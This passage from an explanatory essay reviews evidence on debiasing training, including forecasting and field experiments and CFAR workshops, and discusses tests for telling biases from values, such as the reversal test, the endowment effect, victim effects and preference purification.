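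Each forecast received a Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the probabilities and what happened. Someone who gives an event a 70 per cent chance scores (1 − 0.7)² + (0 − 0.3)² = 0.18 if it happens. A perfect forecast scores 0, and answering 50 per cent to a yes-or-no question always scores 0.5. In the first year, untrained forecasters averaged 0.42 and trained ones 0.38. Across the four years, training improved scores by 6 to 12 per cent.

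This is the best evidence that short training improves judgement about real events. But the analysis included only people who attempted more than 30 questions in a year, so the groups may have become less alike as people dropped out. We also do not know which part of the training helped. In the final year, forecasts that people explained with a comparison class were especially accurate. This is encouraging for the woman with the log, but people may have used comparison classes mostly on questions that suited the method.

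The effects look smaller when reviewers pool many trials. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases* (Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues, 2025) combined 54 randomised trials with 10,941 participants. Briefly's *Can We Train Students' Brains to Be Less Biased?* describes the average improvement as small but significant. According to *Was Elon Right About Cognitive Biases?*, a post by the reviewers, games worked better than lectures, but confirmation bias "won't budge". That is hard to reconcile with the table above. The difference may be partly because Morewedge and colleagues compared people with their own earlier scores, which tends to give bigger numbers than comparing trained people with untrained ones.

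Longer courses may work better. *Critical Thinking Classes Can Debias Reasoning* (Bishop, 2026) compared students who practised several rules of reasoning for a semester with students in philosophy classes without this training. For four of the rules, the effect sizes were above 0.8 and the effects lasted up to 16 months. The training failed for the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of heads makes tails more likely on the next toss.

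*Adieu Bias* gave French speakers short explanations of three standard puzzles. Most of them could then solve similar puzzles, often on their first, intuitive attempt. This matters because a person who had to stop and check every intuition would soon give up. But the new puzzles had the same structure as the old ones, which is rarely true of problems in daily life. *A large-scale study and six-month follow-up of an intervention* is more promising on this point. It taught high school students to avoid seeing causes where there were none, and found an effect six months later on a task with a different set-up and content.

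### Quality of decisions

The best-known test of whether training carries over to an important decision took place at HEC Paris, a French business school. In *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019) had students play the *Missing* game on various dates over about three weeks. The students also worked on a business case in an ordinary class, with no hint that it was connected to the game. Only some of them had played the game by then.

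In the case, each student ran a motor racing team and had to decide whether to enter a race. The case was modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart after a launch in cold weather. One graph showed no clear pattern in the temperatures at which engines had failed. Another showed the temperatures at races without failures. Only a student who compared the two could see that the engine was almost certain to fail in that day's cold. A student already inclined to race could easily stop at the first graph.

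Of the 108 untrained students, 72.2 per cent chose to race, which was the worse choice, compared with 58.8 per cent of the 182 trained students. Trained students were therefore 19 per cent less likely to choose it. (The abstract of *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* originally gave 29 per cent, but the journal's version now gives 19.) Trained students were also less confident in their answers, whichever they chose.

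Sellier and colleagues did not assign the training dates at random. Students picked their own sessions, and those who trained early scored higher on a test of whether people stop to think, perhaps because more careful students signed up sooner. But scores on that test did not predict who chose to race. The gap between early and late trainees was also larger among the 94 students who trained within three days of the case, although one would expect the two groups to be most alike there. Of these students, 48.0 per cent of those who trained before the case chose to race, against 72.7 per cent of those who trained after it.

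It is less clear how long the benefit lasts. Among students who had trained six or seven weeks earlier, 63.2 per cent chose to race, compared with 56.8 per cent of those who had trained within the previous 11 days. The difference could be due to chance, but the earlier group had only 57 students, too few to rule out a fairly serious decline in the benefit. In PsyPost's *Rewiring decision making*, the researchers caution that the result comes from a single field experiment.

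Even if the training has a real and lasting effect, most of the trained students still got the answer wrong. The case also specified their goal, so a student could do well without caring about motor racing or money.

### Success by people's own aims

The psychologist Michael Noetel, who worked on the meta-analysis of 54 trials, says in the University of Queensland's *Change my mind* (2025) that biases can take people further from the truth or from what they want. A bias does not always do both. Morewedge and colleagues mention some evidence that smokers overestimate the dangers of smoking. If they do, correcting this belief might lead them to smoke more, which would take those who want to quit further from their goal.

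The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) tried to help people with their own goals. About 1,900 people have attended its workshops and other programmes of four and a half days or more. CFAR (2025) dates its main period of activity to 2012–2020, and it resumed workshops in 2025 after several quiet years. Its classes covered trigger-action planning, which means deciding in advance what to do when a particular cue appears. The woman might plan to pack her bag when her half-past-five alarm rings. In another exercise, Murphyjitsu, people imagine that their plan has failed, ask what went wrong, and change the plan to prevent it.

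Other techniques deal with motives. *Goal Factoring*, a chapter of CFAR's handbook, tells readers to pick something they do and write down every goal it serves. They then imagine a magic button that would achieve all those goals without the action. If they hesitate to press it, they have probably missed a goal, so they look for it. When the list seems complete, they think up other ways to reach the same goals and build a plan from the best ones. Finally, they imagine carrying out the plan to check that they would be satisfied with it and would do it.

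The chapter's example is Valentine Smith, a CFAR co-founder who had come to resent the hours he spent grading his students' work. Grading gave students feedback, motivated them and showed that he cared, among other things. He tried the button, hesitated, and found more goals that he had overlooked. He eventually had students correct their own answers in red pen during the test, with the solution on the board, which met his goals in much less time.

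The woman could try the same thing with her late evenings. Suppose the button would finish all her work by six and keep everyone's good opinion of her, and she still did not want to press it. That would be some evidence, though not proof, for the colleague who thinks she enjoys being there, since people also hesitate out of habit or nerves. The chapter rates the support for goal factoring as "anecdotally strong" and says the technique does not come from any particular body of psychological research.

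CFAR tried to find out whether its workshops changed people's lives. Keys's *2015 Longitudinal Study* surveyed 196 participants shortly before a four-day workshop, and 135 of them responded again about a year later. On the same scale as the table above, happiness had risen by 0.19, satisfaction with life by 0.17 and satisfaction with work by 0.36, while feeling stuck had fallen by 0.31. The largest gain, 0.45, was in how effectively people said they approached their projects, including whether they finished them. Income and working hours had not changed.

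The survey found no change in cognitive biases, but its design made a change hard to detect. Each participant answered the bias questions only once, half of them before the workshop and half after, and on three of the four measures the groups were too small to show any bias at all. On the fourth, a logic puzzle, the share of correct answers rose from 34 to 43 per cent, which could easily be chance. So even if the workshops made people happier, we have no evidence that they did it by reducing bias. Keys notes that people might also have benefited from a new friend or a conversation over dinner.

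We also can't be sure that the workshops caused the gains. There was no control group, because CFAR would have had to find people who wanted to come and make them wait a year. People who sign up when they feel stuck will often feel less stuck a year later whatever they do. Keys asked CFAR's staff, without telling them why, whether participants tended to arrive at a high or a low point in their lives. The staff leaned slightly towards a high point, but these were only impressions. People who did not reply to the survey may have benefited less, although the results were no weaker for two workshops where persistent reminders raised the response rate to 88 per cent.

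Self-reporting is a bigger worry, because participants rated their own lives for the organisation that had taught them, and a workshop can teach people which answers sound good. CFAR taught that it is wise to think about obstacles in advance, then asked people how often they did so, and that question contributed to the largest gain in the survey. An earlier trial did have a control group, comparing 15 applicants admitted at random with 17 controls. It found no clear rise in income, happiness or exercise after a year, but it could have detected only very large effects.

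Morewedge and colleagues also cite indirect evidence from research in which less biased decision makers had a lower risk of alcohol and drug use. This is a correlation, and a stable life may make it easier to think clearly. Overall, the evidence that debiasing helps people achieve their own aims is thin. The CFAR survey comes closest to testing this, but it measured general outcomes such as happiness, not whether people got what they had said beforehand they wanted from the year.

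### Whether the aims stay the same

The word "remove" in step 4 is too strong. The most successful game cut bias scores by 46 per cent immediately and by 35 per cent after two months, which leaves more than half of the bias in place. A reduction may be enough for many people. If the woman's estimates were wrong by twenty minutes instead of an hour, she would get home in time for most bedtimes.

Hardly any of these trials checked whether people's values had stayed the same. For some methods this matters little, since a label in gallons per 100 miles is unlikely to change what a driver cares about. It matters more for longer and more personal programmes. *Reducing Crime and Violence* (Blattman, Jamison and Sheridan, 2016) reports a trial that randomly assigned half of a group of criminally active Liberian men to eight weeks of group therapy that taught self-control and patience. Crime and violence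 fell sharply, although with therapy alone the effect disappeared within a year. But the therapy also aimed to give the men noncriminal values, and the paper concludes that both self-control and values can change in adults. Most people will welcome the result, but it is not a case of helping people to pursue the values they already had.

CFAR's workshops may have had a similar effect, though it wasn't on the syllabus. Anna Salamon, another co-founder, writes in a CFAR fundraising post that she was frightened about the risks of AI and ran the workshops partly to make progress on them. She paid most attention to guests who might work on AI safety or give money. She also counts it as a strength that guests became able to reconsider things they had taken for granted, such as their careers. A guest who changed career afterwards might have recognised an old mistake or might have adopted the organisers'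 priorities, and we couldn't tell which by asking whether the guest was happier a year later.

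## Telling a bias from a value in hard cases

A guest who changes career after a workshop may want to know whether he has corrected a mistake or adopted somebody else's priorities. According to step 3 he can find out, because a person can tell biases apart from values. But the question is often hard even for the person who made the choice, and an outside observer would have less evidence.

### Five tests

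People who call a pattern of choice a bias usually have one of five tests in mind:

1. The aim test: the pattern defeats an aim that the person has. The woman at the office wants to be home by bedtime, and her low estimates keep her late.
2. The relevance test: the choice depends on a feature that the person calls irrelevant. A diner might take whichever pudding comes first in the cafeteria.
3. The reflection test: the person rejects the pattern after thinking it over.
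4. The origin test: the cause of the pattern gives no reason to trust it. Suppose a manager distrusts a new colleague only because her voice reminds him of a teacher he hated. His distrust is no evidence about her.
5. The reversal test: the person thinks it would be bad to have more of something and bad to have less, and cannot explain why the present amount should be the best one.

Any of these tests can mislead. People have several aims, so a pattern that defeats one may serve another, as the woman's colleague suspects of her hopeful estimates. The relevance test, like the axioms, can show that two choices conflict without showing which to give up. Reflection can create new preferences as well as correct old mistakes. Under the origin test, far too many values may count as biases, because every value has some cause.

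### How the reversal test works

Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, set out a way to detect status quo bias, which they define as favouring an option, without good reason, because it keeps things as they are. Their main example is a medically safe method of raising human intelligence. Many people expect the results to be bad on balance. Cleverer people might, for instance, get bored more easily or invent worse weapons.

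If we ask one of these people whether a safe method of lowering intelligence would have good results, she will almost certainly say no. She must then believe that the present level of intelligence is a local optimum, better than one slightly higher or slightly lower. Most levels are not local optima, and nobody picked the present one for its good results, so it would be quite a coincidence if it were one. She therefore needs to explain why it is, and if she can't, we have reason to suspect that she prefers the present level because she is used to it.

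LessWrong's entry on the *reversal test* uses lifespan as its example, and Bostrom and Ord mention a real case. In a report, the US President's Council on Bioethics worried about much longer lives. The council also said that it would not wish for shorter ones and did not consider the present lifespan ideal, but it never explained why a change in either direction would be a loss.

A good explanation removes the suspicion of bias, and Bostrom and Ord discuss four kinds. Evolution may already have found the best amount, as it probably has for the size of the heart relative to the body. The change may cost too much, which could be why the United States is right to keep its old units of measurement. The possible losses may be much larger than the possible gains. Finally, the change may produce different people instead of benefiting anyone who already exists. Bostrom and Ord think none of these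 explanations justifies opposing higher intelligence, but they accept that the cost of change could be a good reason not to make everyone four inches taller. Someone can also pass the test by supporting a change in the opposite direction. The philosopher Michael Sandel, for example, opposes giving parents genetic control over their children, and he seems to think parents already have too much influence.

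Bostrom and Ord add a second version, the double reversal test, to deal with the difficulties and risks of change. In their example, a poison gets into the water supply and will cause mild brain damage. Doctors can offset it exactly with a permanent treatment that raises intelligence, and most of us would want them to. Years later the poison is about to disappear, so everyone will become cleverer than people were before the accident. Should we add new poison to prevent this? If that seems absurd, we apparently think higher intelligence is better, even allowing for the trouble of getting used to it.

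The argument from coincidence is weaker where people have already adjusted the amount themselves. A man who keeps his living room at 20 degrees will reject both 19 and 21, and can explain that he has tried them. Someone who has spent years arranging her working week can say the same. The test is most useful where history or chance set the amount.

Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1991), in *Anomalies*, describe such a case from a survey of California electricity customers. Two groups, one with a much more reliable supply than the other, ranked six combinations of reliability and price. Of the customers with the reliable supply, 60.2 per cent put their own combination first, and only 5.7 per cent preferred the unreliable supply at a 30 per cent lower price. Of those with the unreliable supply, 58.3 per cent put their own first, and 5.8 per cent preferred the reliable one at a 30 per cent higher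 price. Incomes and electricity use differed little between the groups, so it is hard to believe that most customers in both happened to have what suited them. Yet Kahneman and colleagues admit that customers with frequent power cuts may have learned to cope with them, or discovered that they like dinner by candlelight. If so, their preference is real even though its cause was accidental.

### The coffee mugs

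In the best-known experiments on ownership, Kahneman et al. (1990) randomly divided 77 students at Simon Fraser University into three groups. Sellers received a coffee mug and stated whether they would sell it at each price on a list. Choosers had no mug and stated, for each price, whether they would rather receive a mug or the money. Buyers stated whether they would buy a mug at each price. The researchers also ran a version with 117 students in which the shop's price tags stayed on the mugs. The table gives the median value that each group put on a mug.

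| | Sellers | Choosers | Buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 77 students | $7.12 | $3.12 | $2.87 |
| 117 students, price tags left on | $7.00 | $3.50 | $2.00 |

The important comparison is between sellers and choosers. Both went home with either a mug or a sum of money, so at any given price they faced the same two outcomes. But sellers wanted at least twice as much money as choosers before they would go without the mug. Economists call this the endowment effect, and it does not seem to come from confusion about the procedure. In a similar experiment, students first traded imaginary tokens with a fixed cash value and made 13 of the 14 trades that economic theory predicted. When the same students traded mugs, they made six trades where theory predicted 14 or 15.

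By the relevance test this looks like a bias, since few students would say that a mug is worth four dollars more because somebody put it on their desk rather than their neighbour's. But it is harder to find an aim that the sellers defeated. In another experiment described by Kahneman and colleagues, half of a class of 63 received pens. Later everyone could choose between a pen and two chocolate bars, and 56 per cent of the owners chose the pen, compared with 24 per cent of the rest. Yet the owners had rated pens no more attractive than the others had. Owning a thing seems to make it more painful to give up without making it more appealing. If that pain is real, the seller who holds out for $7.12 wants compensation for pain that a chooser would not feel.

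Bostrom and Ord do not count a similar experiment with mugs as a clear case of status quo bias, because people may become attached to what they have and may be responding sensibly to that attachment. Kahneman et al. likewise concluded that the buyers and sellers truly had different preferences.

The attachment could still involve a mistake. Bostrom and Ord cite evidence that people overestimate how long their emotional reactions will last. A seller who expects to miss the mug for a month, but would have forgotten it by the evening, has a false belief that costs her money. Attachment may also matter less than the early experiments suggested. Achtypi, Ashby and colleagues (2020) point to evidence that both buyers and sellers change their valuations when they see market prices, which suggests that beliefs about the market contribute to the gap between them. But different guesses about the shop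 price cannot fully explain the gap, because it was just as striking when everyone could read the price tag.

Attachment to something we already own may be a value rather than a bias. In one experiment with mugs and chocolate bars, 56 per cent of a class with a free choice took the mug. In a class that started with mugs, 89 per cent kept them, and in a class that started with chocolate, only 10 per cent switched to a mug. The free choice looks neutral because the choosers had nothing to be attached to, but most of what people value is already theirs. By the choosers' standard, a man should be willing to exchange his dog for a slightly better-behaved dog of the same breed. Most owners would find this repellent, and they would not change their minds on learning that they got the dog by accident. Whether an attachment to a mug deserves the same respect is up to the person who has it.

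### Hunger and impatience

The effect of hunger on choice is a clearer case. In an experiment that Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen published in 1998, office workers chose a snack to receive a week later. People who were hungry when they chose were more likely to ask for something unhealthy, such as a chocolate bar, than people who had just eaten. Someone who will be hungry when the snack arrives has a reason to want a filling one, but being hungry while choosing is not a reason. Almost anyone would call that hunger irrelevant and prefer to choose without its influence. The relevance, reflection and origin tests all point to a bias.

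The researchers let people choose again when the snacks arrived a week later, and many who had asked for something healthy took something unhealthy. This case is harder to judge. Someone who cares about her health can say that choosing chocolate defeats her aim. But she also likes chocolate, and she may have asked for an apple because choosing healthy food for next week is easy. Reflection may not settle the matter, because she might fault the choice of chocolate when she is full and the choice of an apple when she is hungry. Bostrom and Ord observe that a taste for sugar helped our ancestors when calories were scarce and does harm now that chocolate is always nearby. This explains why chocolate tempts her, but the pleasure she takes in it is still real.

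Impatience about money has the same structure, and algebra helps separate the error from the preference. Suppose a man would rather have $100 today than $110 tomorrow, but would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30. Let d be the fraction of its value that money keeps for him with each extra day of waiting. His first choice means 100 > 110d, so d is below about 0.91. His second means 110d³¹ > 100d³⁰, so d is above about 0.91. No single d fits both choices. If he keeps to this pattern, he will change his mind in 30 days even though only the date will have changed.

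He can become consistent by waiting in both cases or by taking the $100 in both. Under the second option, if d is 0.9 every day, $100 in 30 days is worth only 100 × 0.9³⁰ to him, or about $4 now. Hardly anyone who worked this out would accept it, so on reflection he will probably decide that his impatience today was the mistake.

A much milder impatience could survive this kind of check. Someone might consistently care about each year of her life two per cent less than the year before. She can give a reason, which is that she feels closer to the woman she will be at 40 than to the one she will be at 80. Some philosophers would disagree with her about what matters, because they think a year of her life is worth the same whenever it comes, but she has not defeated any of her own aims.

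### Donors who learned about their own bias

Many donors hardly respond to the number of people they could help. *Scope insensitivity* (Dickert et al., 2015) describes a model in which each further life saved counts for less than the one before, and people care more about the proportion of victims saved than the number. Suppose a man would give $20 to save ten people and $22 to save a thousand. To tell whether he has a bias, we would have to ask him what he wants his giving to achieve. If he wants to save as many lives as he can, he has a bias, because his gifts barely reflect what he cares about. If he wants to do his fair share, and thinks of that as a fixed part of his income, the number of victims has little bearing on how much he should give.

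People also seem to give more to a single victim with a name and a face than to large numbers of victims whom they know only as statistics. Psychologists call this the identifiable victim effect. Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006), in *Sympathy and callousness*, tried to remove it by telling donors about it. They paid 121 people at a university in Pennsylvania five dollars for an unrelated survey, then invited them to give any part of the money to the charity Save the Children. Some read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali who faced severe hunger, and saw her picture. Others read figures on food shortages affecting millions of Africans. Half of the participants had first read a short lesson explaining that people react more strongly to particular victims than to statistics. These were the average gifts:

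| | Rokia | Statistics |
|---|---|---|
| Without the lesson | $2.83 | $1.17 |
| With the lesson | $1.36 | $1.26 |

The lesson cut the difference from $1.66 to $0.10, almost entirely by reducing gifts to Rokia. The average gift across both appeals fell from $2.00 to $1.31.

Later research casts doubt on whether there was anything to correct. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in a register of replications, lists one attempt to repeat the study, by Maier and colleagues in 2024, and records it as a failure. In the original experiment, the type of victim accounted for about 6 per cent of the variation in gifts that the other factors left unexplained. In the replication it accounted for none, and the margin of error allowed for at most 0.3 per cent. An earlier paper, *The elusive power of the individual victim*, had also found no advantage for appeals about one victim over appeals about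 many. According to UK Fundraising's *New study screens charitable giving research for findings that actually replicate*, the effect has failed in field experiments too. The original study is therefore too doubtful to cite as proof that debiasing makes people callous. It is still worth asking what we should say about donors who did respond as that study reported.

The lesson arguably corrected them. They learned a fact about people in general and were still free to give what they liked. Once they knew that a photograph could move them so much, they apparently decided it shouldn't. Small and colleagues also checked whether donors had merely taken the lesson as a hint that they were giving Rokia too much. They taught 99 more people, telling half that donors react more strongly to particular victims and the other half that donors react less strongly to statistics. The wording made no detectable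 difference, although the groups were small.

However, Small and colleagues say there is no correct amount to give. They see the bias only as caring inconsistently, which donors could also have fixed by giving $2.83 to everyone. By the relevance test, the difference between the two gifts is a bias, but the test doesn't show which gift to change. If the donors wanted to help hungry children, the aim test counts against the lesson, because the children got less. Nobody asked the donors afterwards whether they were glad of the change, so we cannot apply the reflection test.

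Donors who had read the lesson did not report significantly less sympathy or distress. But among people who read about Rokia, the correlation between feelings and gifts was 0.55 without the lesson and only 0.34 with it. These figures suggest that donors who had read the lesson still cared about her but gave that feeling less weight. A person could regard this change as growing up or as a small betrayal, and the figures are consistent with either view.

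Two further experiments make the first description harder to accept. In one, people who read only about Rokia gave $2.38 on average, while people who read about her and then saw the statistics gave $1.43. The statistics gave them something new to consider, but it is strange to help a hungry girl less because millions of others are hungry too. In the other experiment, 165 people first either answered questions about their feelings or did simple sums, such as working out how far an object travels in 360 seconds at five feet per minute. Those who did the sums gave less to Rokia, although the sums gave them no reason to. If we distrust people's generosity after seeing a photograph because of what caused it, we also have to distrust their reduced generosity after doing arithmetic.

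Careful thought does not always make people less generous. Small and colleagues cite an experiment in which participants decided who should get subsidised treatment for AIDS. When a second task distracted them, both liberals and conservatives gave less help to patients they blamed for their own infection. With time to think, liberals helped those patients as much as the others, while conservatives still gave them less. Thinking led the two groups to different answers because they had different values. It may have removed an error in one group or in neither, but we cannot say which without deciding whether people who are to blame for their illness deserve less help.

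### Where values come from

A father who pays for his daughter's piano lessons could have spent the money on medicine for strangers. Like the donors who gave more to Rokia, he favours one child over many who need help more. Most parents would call a photograph an irrelevant reason for doing so, but they think that being their daughter is an excellent one. They would still care specially for her after any amount of reflection, and doing so defeats none of their aims. The reversal test is less comfortable for them, because many would not want to care a little more or a little less about their own children compared with other people's, and might struggle to explain why the present balance is right.

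The strongest case against the father is an evolutionary debunking argument, which applies the origin test. Natural selection favours care for relatives because relatives share genes. Under the biologist W. D. Hamilton's rule, a gene for helping relatives tends to spread when rb > c, where r is how closely the two are related, b is what the relative gains and c is what the helper loses, both counted in offspring. For a parent and child r is one half, and for first cousins it is one eighth. This would explain why parents put their own children first whether or not those children matter more. The debunker concludes that the father's conviction is no evidence that he ought to favour his daughter, and that he should give it up as he would any other bias.

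If this argument works, it undermines far more than family feeling. Natural selection can also explain why people dislike pain, enjoy company, resent cheats and want their neighbours' respect. It can explain sympathy for strangers too, perhaps as a by-product of living in small groups where few people were strangers. PhilGoetz made the same point about sex and punishment. Even if concern for everyone equally comes from reasoning rather than from our genes, as a debunker may reply, that reasoning needs a starting point. It usually starts from our evolved concern for particular people and extends it to others on the grounds that they are no different.

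A debunker who applied the evolutionary argument evenly would have few values left to protect from bias. The argument works better against beliefs. A man who learns that his bathroom scales show 70 kilograms whoever stands on them should stop relying on them for his weight, because he wants his belief to match a fact. A father's love for his daughter is not obviously an attempt to match a fact. The philosopher Sharon Street has used the argument in this more limited way, against the view that there are truths about value independent of what anyone cares about. She does not conclude that people should stop caring about their children. Her argument is a problem for a father who holds that view, but not for one who simply loves his daughter, because he has made no claim that natural selection could undermine.

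Bostrom and Ord point out that evolution selects for reproduction, which is different from what makes a life go well, and that cruelty and cheating may once have been useful. So a trait's evolutionary history does not show whether we should keep it. The origin test works best when learning the cause changes the person's own mind. The manager who discovers why he distrusts his colleague will probably want to stop, but the father who reads about Hamilton's rule will probably go on paying for piano lessons.

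### The clear cases

Someone who defends step 3 can answer that hard cases prove very little. Suppose a shop sells two boxes of painkillers with the same ingredient in the same dose, one for $3 and one for $9. A customer buys the expensive box because he assumes it is stronger. He wants only to relieve his pain and save money, so once he reads the label he will switch without any sense of loss. We don't need a theory of human values to see that he made a mistake. If another customer said he likes the expensive brand because his mother always bought it, we wouldn't try to correct him. We can tell these two customers apart by asking a simple question, which suggests that the distinction between biases and values is real, even if the boundary between them is unclear.

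This reply works well for many of the errors that debiasing is meant to fix, including the woman's bad estimates and the driver's confusion about miles per gallon. In these cases the person has a clear aim and a false belief about how to achieve it, and we can check that belief against a clock or a label.

A bias can be obvious while the person's underlying value remains unclear. Bostrom and Ord describe an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman about a disease that will kill 600 people. When the choice was between saving 200 for certain and a one-third chance of saving all 600, 72 per cent took the certain option. When the same certain option was described as 400 deaths, only 22 per cent took it. A person who sees both versions can tell that the wording should not matter, but she may not know whether she is cautious and the talk of deaths made her reckless, or bold and the talk of rescue made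 her timid. She may have had no settled view before she read the question.

Step 3 is therefore true of a person's mistakes about facts and means, and of influences she disowns once she notices them. With attachment, impatience and sympathy, she often has to decide what counts as a reason before any of the tests can produce a result. Two people could decide differently, one selling the mug and the other keeping it, without either having overlooked anything.

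## Whether a rational agent exists beneath the biases

Someone who owns a mug may want twice as much money for it as someone who has yet to choose one, and neither is necessarily wrong. This is a problem for economists who advise governments, because they usually measure how well off people are by how far they get what they prefer. If preferences change with how a shop or form presents the options, there is nothing definite to measure. Many behavioural economists respond with preference purification. They try to work out what a person would have preferred without errors of reasoning, and treat that as the person's true preference.

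The first two steps of the argument for debiasing require that a person has something fairly stable beneath their choices, and that errors make the choices depart from it. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that economists who purify preferences assume an error-free reasoner inside each person, and that psychology does not support this assumption.

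### Three ways to purify a preference

The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein begin their book *Nudge* (2008) with a cafeteria whose customers tend to take whatever is displayed most prominently. The director has to put something there, so she cannot avoid influencing them. Thaler and Sunstein want her to make the customers better off "as judged by themselves". By their standard, a decision is bad if people would not have made it with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. To find out whether a customer called Joe really prefers cake or fruit, the director should work out which he would take if he had all four.

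As Infante and colleagues point out, Sunstein and Thaler had earlier argued that the cafeteria director could not simply give customers what they would choose on their own, because customers have no firm preferences until she arranges the counter. Yet she can serve customers' own judgement only if that judgement does not change with the arrangement. Both claims can be true only if customers have a second, steadier set of preferences behind the shifting ones.

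Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel work from people's actual choices. They separate the objects of choice from conditions that an adviser regards as irrelevant, such as a dish's position on the counter. They first discard choices made when someone couldn't properly take in or use the information. Among the rest, they rank one option above another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. Suppose Joe takes fruit over a stale sandwich wherever they are placed, but takes cake or fruit depending on which is at the front. Fruit then ranks above the sandwich, but neither cake nor fruit ranks above the other.

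Han Bleichrodt, Jose-Luis Pinto and Peter Wakker write for professionals who decide on someone else's behalf, such as a doctor with an unconscious patient. The patient once answered a survey about imaginary treatments, and his answers are not quite consistent. The doctor fits them to prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's model of how people choose between risks. In this model, people give a probability p a decision weight w(p), which may differ from p, and losses count for more than equal gains. The doctor keeps the utilities that the model yields, but replaces w(p) with p and removes the extra weight on losses, which leaves preferences that obey expected utility theory.

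Suppose the patient has a bad knee. His answers imply a utility of 0 for death, 95 for life with the bad knee and 100 for a full recovery. An operation has a 99 per cent chance of curing him and a 1 per cent chance of killing him. If the weight he gives a 99 per cent chance, w(0.99), is 0.91, the operation is worth 0.91 × 100 = 91 to him, which is less than 95, so he would refuse it. After the correction it is worth 0.99 × 100 = 99, and a doctor who follows the method will operate.

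### The argument against purification

Infante and colleagues do not accuse anyone of believing in a little economist who lives inside each person. They mean that purification makes sense only if people behave as though they had one. They list its assumptions in Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *'On the Econ within'*, a reply to the philosopher Daniel Hausman. Together with their objections, the argument runs like this:

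1. Economists purify preferences when choices vary with something that has little or no bearing on the person's interests.
2. The standard is what the person would choose without failures of attention, information, cognitive ability or self-control.
3. Purified preferences express the person's own judgements. They need not match any external fact, such as a price.
4. Purified preferences do not vary with context.
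5. The person must therefore be able, if nothing interferes, to reason his way to judgements that stay the same in every context. This assumed ability is the inner rational agent.
6. Psychologists have not found such an ability, and correct reasoning does not guarantee such judgements.
7. There is therefore no general reason to expect that purified preferences exist.

The third premise excludes easy cases. Some energy companies sell the same product at different prices, with tariffs so complicated that many customers fail to find the cheapest. Infante and colleagues accept that this is a mistake, because everyone would rather pay less for the same thing and the bills show which tariff is cheaper. There is no similar test for whether Joe should choose cake or fruit. An economist could say that fruit is better for him because it is healthier, but she would then be overruling him, like a parent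 who limits a two-year-old's chocolate while accepting that the child knows what he wants.

An economist who gave up the fourth premise could not advise the director on which dish to put at the front, because the economist could tell her only that Joe prefers whichever dish she puts there.

Most defenders of purification would therefore accept the first four premises, at least for the cases that interest them. The dispute is mainly about whether the fifth follows and whether the sixth is true.

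### Joe and SuperReasoner

Thaler and Sunstein make fun of economists who assume that people can think like Einstein, remember as much as IBM's Big Blue and match Gandhi's willpower. Infante and colleagues imagine SuperReasoner, who has all three abilities and knows every published fact, but is otherwise exactly like Joe. Joe would even pay slightly more for whichever of the cake and the fruit is at the front. Infante and colleagues ask whether SuperReasoner's choice would also depend on where they are placed.

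A rational agent might choose as Joe does, if we accept a point that the game theorist Michael Bacharach made about descriptions. Joe prefers the cake when it is at the front and the apple is at the back, but prefers the apple when their positions are swapped. He is inconsistent only if we count the cake as the same thing wherever it stands. Joe may instead see the cake at the front and the cake at the back as different options, and likewise for the apple, in which case his preferences don't contradict each other. Bacharach wrote that decision theory has no "unproblematically given 'same things'", so even a perfect reasoner could not get the right list of options from the theory.

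But this defence, like the one that redescribes the outcomes of Allais's gambles, can excuse almost any pattern of choice. Joe would probably say that an apple is the same whatever its position. Infante and colleagues therefore also consider what happens if reasoning rules out position as a reason for choosing.

A simple calculation shows why the choice may still be open. Let a be the weight Joe gives to enjoyment, and 1 − a the weight he gives to health. Suppose the cake scores 8 for enjoyment and 2 for health, and the fruit scores 4 and 7. The cake is better for Joe if 8a + 2(1 − a) > 4a + 7(1 − a), which requires a to be above 5/9, or about 0.56. SuperReasoner knows the scores exactly and can do the algebra, but he also needs to know a. Perhaps everything Joe has felt and thought about the matter only places a somewhere between 0.5 and 0.6, a range that includes 5/9. If so, being cleverer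 would not help SuperReasoner, because there is no further fact to discover.

He still has Joe's feelings, so he feels drawn to the dish at the front. He could use his willpower to resist the cake if he had concluded that the fruit was better, but he has not. Infante and colleagues believe that he would break no principle of sound reasoning by following his inclination. His choices could then vary with the display, as Joe's do, without his having made a mistake.

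The usual argument that a rational person must have a complete ranking, and that SuperReasoner should therefore settle on a value for a and stick to it, is a money pump. But Infante and colleagues mention a person who refuses every exchange, whatever she starts with and whatever she is offered. No trader can take her money, yet no single ranking of the options explains her choices. Thoma (2020), in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, is more open to the idea that rationality requires people to settle such questions, but she agrees that this would not help the director. If SuperReasoner picks 0.53 arbitrarily, he will always take the fruit, which reveals nothing about Joe, who never picked a number. Steering Joe towards fruit on this basis might stop him from doing something that was never against his interests.

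Infante and colleagues suppose, without proving it, that the weights do not determine whether Joe prefers cake or fruit. Some people's values may well be precise enough to determine that choice every time. But an economist who claims to know Joe's true preference has to show that Joe's values are this precise, and his shifting choices are hardly evidence that they are.

### The slow system

Psychologists often divide thinking into System 1, which is fast and automatic, and System 2, which is slow and reflective. Thaler and Sunstein use this division to organise their account of human error, so one might naturally identify the inner rational agent with System 2.

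Infante and colleagues think that evolution makes an inner rational agent unlikely. System 1 evolved before System 2, so it must once have produced reasonably successful behaviour without help. Kahneman describes System 2 as support for System 1 in difficult cases, and a system that evolved to help with hard problems may not be able to run a life by itself. In the cafeteria, Joe's slow thinking can recall that he meant to eat less sugar, and it could even work out that the threshold is 5/9, but it does not follow that slow thinking has its own value for a.

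They also draw on Kahneman's earlier remark that rational choices need a psychological explanation as much as irrational ones do. Displaying the cake prominently may draw Joe's attention to how good it would taste and raise a from 0.53 to 0.58, while a display with fruit at the front leaves a at 0.53. Attention explains both choices equally well, and labelling one correct and the other an error doesn't improve either explanation.

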